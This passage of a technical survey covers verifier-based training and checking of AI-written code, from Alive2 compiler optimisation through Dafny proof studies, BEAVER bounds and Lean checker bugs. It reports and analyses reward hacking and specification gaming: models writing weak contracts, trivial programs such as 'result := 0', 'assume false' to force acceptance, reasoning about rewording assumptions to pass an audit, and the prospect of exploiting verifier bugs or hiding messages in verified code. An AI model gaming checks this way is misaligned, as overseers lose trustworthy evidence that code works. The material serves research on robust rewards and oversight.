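| Verified copies of the input | 56.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Valid code with the wrong behaviour | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Inconclusive | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Fang and colleagues write that Model-Latency produces different, correct code in 90% of cases. Without the copies, the figure is about 88%, compared with 16.4% for the base model.

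When Alive2 didn't verify the model's version of a function, the researchers used the original in the speed comparison. Model-Latency made the code 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimised version on average, while `instcombine` made it 2.39 times as fast. The model's code was faster than `instcombine`'s for 20.1% of functions, slower for 22.6%, and equally fast for the rest. Choosing the faster of the two for each function gave a 17% improvement over `instcombine` alone.

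In one example, a function stores zeros in both halves of a 64-bit variable and then returns it. `instcombine` kept the stores, while the model replaced the whole body with "return 0". In another, the function's result depends only on constants. `instcombine` computed the result, −159, but the model left seven arithmetic instructions in place.

Some of the model's advantages may disappear in a normal optimised build, which runs other LLVM passes besides `instcombine`. Fang and colleagues note that the model seems to have learned simplifications that belong to those other passes, but they compare it only with `instcombine` and unoptimised code.

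The model did better on speed and correctness than models more than ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Comparing the four stages shows why the share of verified outputs can be misleading. Only 50.1% of Model Zero's outputs were verified, compared with 73.2% of the base model's, yet its code was faster on average because it attempted optimisations instead of mostly copying the input. Model-Correctness reduced estimated running time by 38% on average, and adding the speed reward increased the reduction to 51%.

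Each stage improved on the previous one but also added more training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Alive2's error messages. The researchers suggest that Model-Latency was slightly more accurate than Model-Correctness because it no longer had to write error messages, but the difference was only 14 functions and could easily be chance.

### What the results cover

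Fang and colleagues excluded functions longer than 2,048 tokens because language models tend to do worse on long inputs.

They also kept only functions for which Alive2 could prove `instcombine`'s own version correct, dropping those where it found an error, met undefined behaviour or ran out of time. They applied this filter to both the training and test sets, which helps explain why only 1.5% of the results were inconclusive. On functions that are harder for Alive2 to verify, the share of verified outputs would probably be lower, even if the model's code were equally good.

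The researchers estimated the speed-ups by adding up LLVM's estimated cost of each instruction on an ARM processor, and didn't time the programs. The estimate counts every instruction once, so removing an instruction from a loop that runs a million times counts the same as removing one that runs once. It also ignores that the processor can execute several instructions at once. Fang and colleagues consider these simplifications acceptable for peephole optimisation but not for larger changes such as loop unrolling.

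### Training does not replace the check at use

After this training, 237 of Model-Latency's 4,386 outputs were valid code that did the wrong thing. An ordinary compiler would reject the invalid outputs but compile these. If someone used the model without a verifier on a program with 100 similar functions, about five would be wrong. Assuming the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 were right would be around 0.4%.

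The trained model made more of these errors than the base model, 5.4% against 4.2%, because it changed nearly every function, while the base model mostly copied them unchanged. About 6% of the trained model's changes were wrong, compared with 20% of the base model's. Without a check, the training would have increased the number of wrong functions in the finished program.

If a sound verifier checks each proposed change when the model is used, the guarantee is the same for the base model and the trained model. Training only reduces the number of samples needed to get a verified change. If all functions were equally hard and the samples were independent, the base model would need about six samples on average and the trained model just over one.

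A system can also use a verifier to check a model's output without training the model on the verdicts. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, fine-tuned a model to delay calculations until the program needs their results. The training examples came from Wyvern, a hand-written optimiser, and the model received no verifier feedback during training. Alive2 checked the model's rewrites only when it was in use. Nineteen programs failed at first, 17 of them solely from syntax errors, and the model repaired all 19 in two to nine rounds.

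The resulting programs took almost twice as long to run on average as Wyvern's, although 9.8% were faster. Singh and colleagues suggest adding verifier-based rewards in future work. Their task and model differ too much from LLM-VeriOpt's for a comparison to show how much such rewards would help.

LLM-VeriOpt uses Alive2 to train the model, check its output and measure its success. If Alive2 wrongly accepts a rewrite, the model receives a reward for it, the compiler uses it, and it counts towards the 89.9%. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong verdict, probably because it limits loop iterations. They think such cases are rare because peephole optimisation seldom changes loops. More ambitious training would give a model more opportunities to find these gaps, and finding them would raise the share of verified outputs. Detecting this would require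 a separate check of the accepted functions, such as a Lean proof or extensive tests.

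## Training on program proofs, and how models game the specification

In LLM-VeriOpt, the original function was the specification, and the model couldn't change it. Contracts leave more room for *specification gaming*, which means getting a program accepted by weakening or getting around the specification instead of writing correct code. A model can write a weak contract for itself, or find a program that satisfies someone else's contract but doesn't do what was intended. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with this problem during training, all using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

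### Why the evidence comes from Dafny

A Dafny file contains the contract, the code and any hints that the proof needs:

```dafny
method Double(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y == 2 * x
{
  y := x + x;
}
```

Dafny's keywords `requires` and `ensures` mean the same as in ACSL. It lists each proof obligation that its solver couldn't prove, with the line number, so one command gives a training system a verdict and the reasons for it. Researchers have also published thousands of Dafny tasks with contracts, whereas the Scania researchers had to derive their C contracts by hand.

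Dafny is a higher-level language than C. Its `int` type has no upper limit, so `x + x` can't overflow, and its programs never free memory themselves, so they can't use freed memory. A model can game a contract in much the same way in either language, so the lesson about gaming should carry over to low-level code. The success rates may not, since none of the three studies trained a model on C, eBPF or GPU code.

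### When the model writes the specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny programs that had none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already written reference specifications for 20,000 programs. The researchers used 3,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning and another 4,500 for reinforcement learning.

At first, the reward depended only on whether the annotated program compiled and verified. The share of programs that verified rose during training, but the specifications got worse. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove and kept trivial ones. For the body of `Double`, all of these specifications verify:

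| Specification | Weakness |
|---|---|
| No clauses at all | Allows any result |
| `ensures y % 2 == 0` | Allows any even result |
| `requires x == 0` and `ensures y == 2 * x` | Covers only one input |
| `ensures y == 2 * x` | None |

The verification reward is the same for all four, and the empty specification is the easiest to write.

Yan and colleagues therefore added a second reward, for specifications at least as strong as the reference. If P stands for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, Dafny must prove two statements:

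P_ref ⇒ P_new

P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

The first check requires the new specification to allow every input the reference allows, which rules out `requires x == 0`. The second check requires the new postcondition to imply the reference postcondition on those inputs. The clause `y % 2 == 0` fails this check, because x = 3 and y = 0 satisfy it but don't satisfy `y == 2 * x`. An impossible postcondition would pass, since a false statement implies anything, but the verifier would then reject the program.

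The second reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. The researchers then tested the 14-billion-parameter model on 300 harder programs, each built from several functions that call one another. After reinforcement learning, 14.0% of its specifications passed verification, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone. The share that both passed and were at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, so nearly half of the verified specifications still failed this comparison.

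If Claude's reference specification omits a property, a new specification that also omits it can still get the full reward. The trained model sometimes wrote stronger specifications than Claude's, but it got no extra reward for them. The task also starts from existing code, so a specification can describe a bug in that code and still verify. For example, if the body of `Double` were `y := x + x + 1`, the specification `y == 2 * x + 1` would verify.

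### When the given specification is weak

For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write Dafny code for contracts supplied with the tasks. The model wrote one program per attempt, with no chance to repair it. The reward was 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. Even a program that verified got no reward if its contract differed from the original or if it contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, two ways of getting Dafny to skip a proof.

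The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the partial credit, this means between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at the peak. Tan examined the model's answers to five tasks and found three patterns that raised the reward without the model doing the intended programming.

In a task called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative. The model's entire program was `result := 0;`, which satisfies the contract without solving the problem.

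Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract referred to a supplied helper function that already calculated the answer as a × b − a − b + 1, and the model called that function. Tan counts this as specification gaming because the model received the reward without working out the calculation. The program is still correct, so this pattern makes for poor training but doesn't harm the user.

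The third pattern came from the partial credit. The model moved towards standard templates that compiled, even when they didn't verify.

None of these programs changed the contract, so the checks for cheating didn't detect them. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that altered the contract or used a forbidden construct. The Cowbell program did neither, so it would count as a full success. Tan acknowledges that such checks can't detect a weak contract. Five tasks are too few to show how common the problem was, but the training data caused it.

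Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the contract matched the English description, how much of the solution the contract revealed, and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment. Because a language model did the rating, some weak contracts may have passed.

Filtering the tasks made the reward more meaningful but much harder to earn. On the remaining tasks, the same kind of training raised the average held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward had fallen to 0.097 by the end of training. Tan reports this last figure as a pass rate of 9.7%. However, a model whose programs always compiled and never verified would score 0.1, so perhaps almost none of the final model's programs verified.

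A further experiment let the model try each task up to four times and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. A success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), so earlier successes earned more. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis highlights an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but that compares one attempt by a 7-billion-parameter model with four attempts by a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's starting point, 5.4%, is the better baseline.

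Little of the improvement came from repair. Of 90 successes in the held-out logs, 87 came on the first attempt. The model failed its first attempt in 233 other cases and recovered in only three of them. In the training logs, the model later gave empty or nearly empty answers in more than half of the cases where its first attempt failed.

### Fixing the obligations in advance

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward that gives credit for partial proofs and penalises changes to the contract. In the main task, the model receives a fixed contract and writes the code and the proof hints. It has 20 turns to run the verifier, execute the program or submit an answer, and is scored on its best submission.

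A simple reward for a partial proof is the fraction of obligations proved. But a model could raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as by giving every loop the invariant `true`, which always holds. Ma and colleagues prevent this by counting the obligations before the model starts, using the contract with the code removed.

They sort the obligations into categories. If category c has N_c obligations at the start and the submitted program has e_c failures in that category, the proved share is

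r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these shares over the categories that occur in the task. Postconditions have weight 1. Preconditions of called functions and safety conditions, such as array bounds, have weight 0.5. Loop invariants and termination have weight 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety conditions, and a program fails one of each. The shares are 0.75 and 0.5, so

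Ω = (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

An *integrity audit* then checks the submission in two ways. It compares the contract in the submitted program with the original, clause by clause. It also searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a statement without proof, such as `assume` statements and axioms. The final score is

s = Ω − 1.0·A − 3.0·P + 2.0·V.

A is 1 if the contract has changed, P is 1 if the model has added a forbidden construct, and V is 1 if the program verifies and passes both parts of the audit. Otherwise each is 0.

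| Submission | Ω | Penalty | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of the original contract | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof, as in the example | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Verifies only after a change to the contract | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifies only by assuming an obligation | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

The verifier accepts the programs in the last two rows, but the audit rejects them. A model that never submits anything gets −1.5, which is higher than the score for assuming what it had to prove.

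In one logged case, the contract was impossible to satisfy. It required the method to return a natural number z with x < z² < y whenever y − x was greater than 2, but no such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model wrote `assume false`, from which Dafny can derive anything, and Dafny reported success. The audit scored the program −3 because it also found a method signature missing. The model's next turn included reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass. The model should have reported that the contract was impossible, but the system had no action for that.

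The partial credit has a weakness too. In another logged case, the model had to find two array elements that add up to a target. Its first program moved inwards from both ends of the array, which works only if the array is sorted, and the contract didn't say it was. Dafny couldn't prove the loop invariants, but Ω was still 1 because the postconditions followed from the invariants, which Dafny assumes when it checks the code that relies on them. The failed invariants didn't count towards Ω, because a contract without code has no loops.

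The model's final program was correct but lacked some invariants, and its Ω was only 0.67. The wrong program therefore received more partial credit than the correct one. The bonus limits this problem because it goes only to complete proofs. A helper model that Ma and colleagues had trained to write proof hints added the missing invariants, and the correct program scored 3.

In a second task, the model receives correct code and only has to write the proof hints. The researchers also test for facts that a hidden reference proof establishes, such as its loop invariants. They insert each fact as an assertion that the model's own invariants must prove. They don't insert it as another invariant, because Dafny assumes a loop's invariants when it checks that an iteration preserves them, so the fact would help prove itself. When they tried inserting the facts as invariants in programs that had only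 trivial invariants, most of the facts passed, whereas only about a third as many passed as assertions.

### Results with the audited reward

The main results are for a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 that wrote both code and proof. On 124 held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, training raised the share that verified and passed the audit from 66.1% to 93.5%. Without the helper model, the share was 88.7%. It was only 71.0% when training used a reward of 1 for a complete, honest proof and 0 for anything else, with otherwise identical settings.

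Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks on which every attempt fails, since a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal there. That may not fully explain the gap, because when the model only had to write proof hints, it started from nearly the same level (67.4%), yet the pass-or-fail reward did almost as well as the new one (75.2% against 76.7%).

The second benchmark, SWE-Proof, is based on real issues in Python projects. For each issue, the model writes and proves a small separate program that captures the behaviour a fix should produce. The verified share rose from 56.3% to 100%. The paper gives 109 held-out tasks, but 56.3% isn't a possible share of 109. That figure would fit 18 out of 32, so the perfect score may come from a much smaller set. In all these experiments, the researchers picked the version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks, which makes the results somewhat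 better than they would be on new tasks.

In another experiment, the model also had to change the real Python project. An issue counted as fixed if the change passed the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. The share of issues fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The training reward also included hidden tests of this kind, so proofs alone may not explain the improvement.

In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the proofs verified but only 72.5% of the changes passed the tests. So in at least 16 of the 109 cases, the model proved its small program correct, but its change to the project, which the proof did not cover, failed the tests.

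Repair improved far more than in Tan's experiment. When its first submission on a DafnyBench task failed, the model eventually succeeded in 38.2% of cases early in training and 53.7% late in training. On SWE-Proof, the figure rose from 27.6% to 89.3%. The two studies differ in model, reward and number of turns, so the reason for the larger improvement is unclear.

### Why a sound verifier doesn't prevent gaming

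Even a sound verifier can't check whether the specification matches what the user wanted. If the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts the program, training makes every accepted program more likely, whether or not it does the intended job. The model learns to write whichever kind is easier to find.

Suppose that before training, 2% of a model's programs do the intended job, 10% satisfy the contract without doing it, and the verifier rejects the rest. If training makes both kinds of accepted program more likely in the same proportion until the verifier accepts every program, the acceptance rate rises from 12% to 100%, and every proof is valid. The share of programs that do the job rises from 2% to 17%, and the share that pass without doing it rises from 10% to 83%.

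A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates the written property, so e = 0 for that property in the formulas for repeated sampling. The verifier in this example still accepts about 10% of the programs that don't do the intended job. Repeated sampling would deliver the same mixture of accepted programs, but training also teaches the model to prefer the shortcut, which it may then use on new tasks.

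### What a frozen contract and an audit can't detect

Developers can stop a model from editing the contract by freezing it and auditing every submission. Early in Ma and colleagues' DafnyBench training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. The largest model's rate then fell to almost zero. Some of the early failures were probably careless edits rather than attempts to cheat, but the penalty for failing discouraged both.

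Freezing a weak contract does not make it stronger. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, the Cowbell program would score 3, because its proof covers the whole original contract and uses no assumptions. DafnyBench may contain similar tasks. Tan's collection included 443 DafnyBench tasks, and the filter removed 149 of them as unfaithful, too revealing or too easy. The 93.5% therefore measures how often contracts were proved, and the share of programs that do what a user would want may be lower.

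Ma and colleagues point out that searching for forbidden constructs requires a complete list for each language, and a model could earn the full reward with a construct missing from the list. Comparing contracts is more robust because it requires an exact match with a known original.

An audit also can't detect a soundness bug in the verifier. A program that triggers one leaves the contract intact and contains no forbidden construct, so it gets the full score. Tan's first experiment alone involved about 200,000 calls to the verifier, which gives a model many chances to find a rare bug. If one of eight attempts at a task succeeds this way and the others fail, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of about 2.6, so training strongly favours repeating the exploit.

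Better specifications reduce the first problem, and a second, independent verifier reduces the last. Tests hidden from the model can reveal both kinds of error, as they did for the faulty Python fixes. But if developers use the test results as a reward, the model can learn to exploit gaps in the tests too.

### Using these rewards for low-level code

For eBPF, acceptance by the kernel's verifier would be a poor reward on its own, because the verifier checks only safety. A training system would also need functional tests or a reference program.

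A reference program is harder to game than most contracts because it specifies the result for every input on which its behaviour is defined. A reward for speed would still encourage a model to drop stack canaries and other checks that matter only after undefined behaviour has occurred.

An audit for C would have to cover more than `assume`. Preconditions, loop bounds and harnesses can also hide errors, but they have legitimate uses, so a list of forbidden constructs wouldn't be enough. The developers would have to set the preconditions, bounds and harnesses in advance, as Ma and colleagues do with the contract, or check each one separately.

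Partial credit may also be harder to give. Frama-C's WP plugin reports each unproved goal, so a system could calculate something like the obligation ratio, but the kernel's verifier stops at the first error, and Alive2 gives one verdict for the whole function. These three studies don't test partial credit with such tools, or with C's pointers and fixed-width integers.

The closest evidence comes from Verus, a verifier for Rust, which programmers use for much of the same work as C. Ma and colleagues tested their Dafny-trained model on 93 Verus tasks without further training. It solved 36.6% of them, up from 17.2% before the Dafny training, so some of the skill carried over. But the trained model used up all its turns on 91% of the tasks, and 70.4% of its turns contained no action the system could carry out. The researchers think it was struggling with Rust and Verus syntax.

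## From one verified program to the model and the system around it

When a sound verifier accepts a program, it establishes a property of that program only. People often also want to know how reliable the model is and whether it is safe to run its code. Here are three claims about a model that writes packet filters:

- This filter never reads outside the packet.
- At least 99% of the filters the model writes never read outside the packet.
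- A server that runs the model's filters is safe.

A proof can establish the claim about one filter, but the model's next filter may be faulty. The 99% claim doesn't show whether any particular filter is among that 99%. The server can be unsafe even if every filter has a proof, because a filter may drop the wrong packets or the rest of the server may have faults.

The model's failure rate matters most when nobody can check each output, perhaps because no verifier exists for the property.

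### Estimating a failure rate from samples

The simplest way to estimate a model's failure rate is to draw outputs at random and check them. If the model fails with probability p, the chance that n independent outputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if all 300 outputs pass, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

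Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. If one of the 300 outputs fails, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The result applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test. Suppose the model always fails on requests that involve one rare network protocol, and these make up 0.1% of that distribution. A test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of including none of them, and its conclusion that the failure rate is below 1% would be correct for that distribution. But a customer who uses the protocol in 20% of requests would see a failure rate of at least 20%, and an attacker who chose the prompts could raise it to 100%.

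### BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities, which sampling does not, to calculate bounds on the probability that the model's output satisfies a given constraint. The bounds hold with certainty, but only for one prompt at a time. BEAVER builds a tree of prefixes (possible beginnings of an output) and adds up the probabilities of the outputs that satisfy the constraint. The probability of each output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

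Suppose the prompt asks for a line of C that reads a name into a buffer, under the constraint that the output never calls `gets`, which reads input without limiting its length. For simplicity, each function name is one token and the rest of the line is another.

The model starts with `fgets` with probability 0.75, `scanf` with probability 0.15 and `gets` with probability 0.1. BEAVER discards the `gets` branch immediately, since nothing the model writes afterwards can remove the call. It then expands the most likely remaining branch, `fgets`. From there, the model finishes the line and stops with probability 0.8, so this complete, acceptable output has a total probability of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Next, BEAVER expands `scanf`. The model produces an acceptable output in 60% of these cases and adds a call to `gets` in 20%.

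| Step | Satisfies | Violates | Unexplored | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| Expand the root | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | [0, 0.9] |
| Expand `fgets` | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | [0.6, 0.9] |
| Expand `scanf` | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.18 | [0.69, 0.87] |

After the `fgets` step, outputs with a total probability of 0.6 satisfy the constraint, outputs with 0.1 violate it, and the remaining 0.3 is unexplored. The true probability of satisfying the constraint is therefore between 0.6, if every unexplored output violates it, and 0.9, if every one satisfies it. Bounds computed this way are sound at every step, so a user can stop at any time.

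The experiments compared BEAVER with a simpler method that samples whole outputs and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. That method is also sound, but it wastes computation on repeated outputs and on finishing outputs that have already broken the constraint. Each method could run the model up to 100 times per prompt, and each run gave the probabilities for the next token.

In one experiment, the models wrote formulas to solve 100 mathematical word problems, and Z3 checked whether each formula was right. In another, they completed Rust code in 204 tasks after a jailbreak prompt that encouraged insecure code. Suresh and colleagues called a task risky if the upper bound showed that the model had more than a 10% chance of violating the constraint.

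| Model | Correct formulas, by sampling | Correct formulas, by BEAVER | Risky Rust tasks, by sampling | Risky Rust tasks, by BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1–43.3% | 34.3–35.6% | 9 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6–70.4% | 39.5–43.9% | 1 | 53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4–54.1% | 40.4–42.6% | 2 | 86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0–55.2% | 43.5–45.4% | 0 | 50 |

A third experiment tested whether the models would reveal real email addresses from a public collection of messages at Enron, an energy company. BEAVER identified 66 to 69 of 100 prompts as risky, depending on the model, while sampling identified 15 to 20.

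The Rust results depend on a detector that searches for insecure patterns. BEAVER's bounds apply to how often the detector would raise an alarm, which may differ from how often the code is insecure. Tasks that BEAVER didn't flag as risky aren't necessarily safe. Showing that a task is safe would require a high lower bound.

BEAVER works only with *prefix-closed* constraints. If an output satisfies such a constraint, so does every prefix of it, so later text can't undo a violation. "Never calls `gets`" is prefix-closed, but "compiles" is not, because half a program usually doesn't compile even if the finished program will. "Never writes out of bounds" isn't either, because a function that would be unsafe for some inputs does no harm if later code never calls it with those inputs.

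Users can sometimes replace a constraint with a prefix-closed one, such as "can still become a valid formula". The word-problem experiment did this for grammar and checked correctness only once the formula was complete. A system could likewise run a sound verifier on complete C programs, but BEAVER would have little to discard before a program was complete.

Length is a bigger obstacle. The outputs in these experiments had at most 32 tokens. If a model gives each token of a 500-token program a probability of 99%, the whole program has a probability of only 0.7%, so BEAVER would have to explore a very large number of alternatives. BEAVER couldn't complete even one program of that length with 100 runs of the model.

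BEAVER also needs the model's full token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. The bounds change with the sampling settings too. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.33, which makes likely tokens even likelier, raised the number of risky Rust tasks for Qwen3-4B from 68 to 110.

### Disagreement between samples

Both methods need a way to tell a good output from a bad one. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, estimate a minimum error rate without a specification, a reference program or known correct answers. They have a model write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong.

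Let E be the probability that a random program gives the wrong output on a random input. Let I, the *incoherence*, be the probability that two independently written programs disagree on a random input. They can disagree only if the first is wrong, which has probability E, or the second is wrong, which also has probability E. Therefore

I ≤ 2E, so E ≥ I/2.

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, and each input has exactly one correct output, their average error rate is at least 5%. This bound may not hold for a task such as "return the position of a largest element", where two correct programs can disagree when there is a tie.

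Incoherence gives no upper limit on the error. It is zero if every program makes the same mistake, for example if a model always writes an absolute-value function that fails on the smallest integer. After 299 random comparisons without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the incoherence is at most 1%, but the error rate could still be much higher.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. With ten programs per task, disagreement between the programs detected 69% of the tasks on which a model made errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, and it never flagged a task without errors. Using 50 programs raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP. The measure is therefore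 useful for comparing models and finding tasks they get wrong, but it can't establish that a model is reliable.

### Requiring a proof before AI-written code runs

Even a model that never wrote a faulty program could be part of an unsafe system. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that people should rely on AI-written code and AI-designed machines only if the code and machines come with machine-checked proofs of safety. David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues develop a related framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

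The framework has three parts. A world model describes what each of the AI's outputs would cause, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model. Every output has to pass this check before it can affect the world. The tools for low-level code have the same parts on a smaller scale. In Alive2, for instance, the world model is a definition of what LLVM's instructions do.

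Such a system is safe only if people can write the specifications, models can find the proofs, the proof checkers are reliable, and the world model matches reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that this approach will work for the most serious threats any time soon. A co-author of the framework paper answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

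### Writing the specification

One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. Dickson objects that somebody would first have to define harm, and that a sequence can cause harm in many ways. Misinformation is even harder to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context, so requiring a chatbot to show only genuine images isn't enough.

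A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is much easier to write than a definition of harm, but it doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on it.

The co-author agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. For something like a power grid, engineers could specify which states the system must never enter, without formalising everything people value. They could also keep a simple backup controller ready. The verifier would then only have to prove that, over the next few steps, the backup could still return the system to safety. If the verifier couldn't prove this, the backup would take over from the AI.

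The Linux kernel's verifier applies one general safety specification to every eBPF program, so nobody has to write a new one for each program. But specifications of what a program should do are often too weak, and a model can write code that meets them without doing what was intended.

Astrogator (2025) is meant to let users check such a specification themselves. It works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing servers. The system represents the user's request in a formal language that resembles English, and the user confirms that this version matches what they meant. Astrogator then checks the model's code against it. In tests, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

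If Astrogator accepted the other 8% of incorrect programs, it would not be a sound check of the user's intent. If half of a model's programs were correct, about 9% of the accepted ones would then be wrong. These figures don't measure how often a user would confirm a formal statement that leaves something out.

Even a good specification usually allows many programs, and the model chooses among them. An untrusted model could use this freedom to hide a message or a harmful effect in a program that passes verification. The co-author suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The model could then only give the one correct answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most programming tasks have many correct solutions, and even renaming a variable produces a different program. The co-author therefore also suggests a weaker requirement that limits how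 much information the choice of solution can contain.

### Finding the proofs

Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he objects that modelling and specification are harder, and that AI may not help much with them until it is superhuman, which would be too late. The co-author expects AI assistants to help sooner by drafting parts of a world model, suggesting corrections and looking for surprising consequences. People would still write and review the model, because an AI that built it alone could introduce errors by mistake or on purpose.

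Proof finding has improved rapidly since this exchange. The co-author cited a rise in the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems, from 26% to 63% in a year. By 2026, Anthropic had announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Trivet and LARK offer similar evidence for compiler rewrites and GPU kernels.

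None of this answers Dickson's objection about modelling. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### The proof checker and the software beneath it

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. This would also be true of two functions that copy their input, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method. A Lean presentation (2026) reports that lean-zip passed the test suite.

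*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes how a blogger tested this code in April 2026 and found two bugs. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't assume the code was correct, then had the agent look for vulnerabilities. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. The fuzzers, sanitizers and other tools found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million runs.

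One of the bugs was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Each archive records the size of its data, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program. The agents hadn't written any theorems about this part, so the bug didn't contradict a proof.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, this sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into a 23-byte space and writes past its end.

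The failure was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base. Lean's kernel hadn't accepted a false proof, and the theorem about compression was still true. But the theorem describes functions in Lean's logic, while the computer runs a compiled program that depends on the runtime, so "verified" didn't mean that the whole program was free of memory errors.

Three months later, developers fixed two bugs in the kernel itself. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. It didn't affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

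The second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour after somebody reported the bug on 28 July, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

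Independent checkers offer some protection against such bugs. Lean has several, including nanoda, which is written in Rust and did not have this bug but had a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs, according to Lean's notes for the later release (2026). Two checkers with different bugs are unlikely to accept the same false proof by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can write a false proof that both checkers accept.

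A bug outside the kernel can also get a false theorem accepted if the proof relies on compiled code. Trail of Bits found a string function that, for one extreme input, returned an empty string according to its logical definition but the whole original string when compiled. This mismatch allowed a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction Lean could derive anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof worked only with a feature that adds the compiler to the trusted base, which Lean lists as an extra axiom. A system such as Trivet, which rejects added axioms, would refuse the proof.

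Lean's proofs still have value despite these bugs. The developers fixed the known kernel bugs quickly, though users must recheck previously accepted proofs after each fix. As with the eBPF verifier, the risk is greatest with a model that has learned to search for such bugs.

### Matching the model to the world

A proof about software relies on rules that are mostly known, because people wrote them. But a drone or a DNA synthesiser acts on the physical world, so its verifier needs a mathematical model of the relevant parts of that world. Dickson considers this perhaps the most critical problem.

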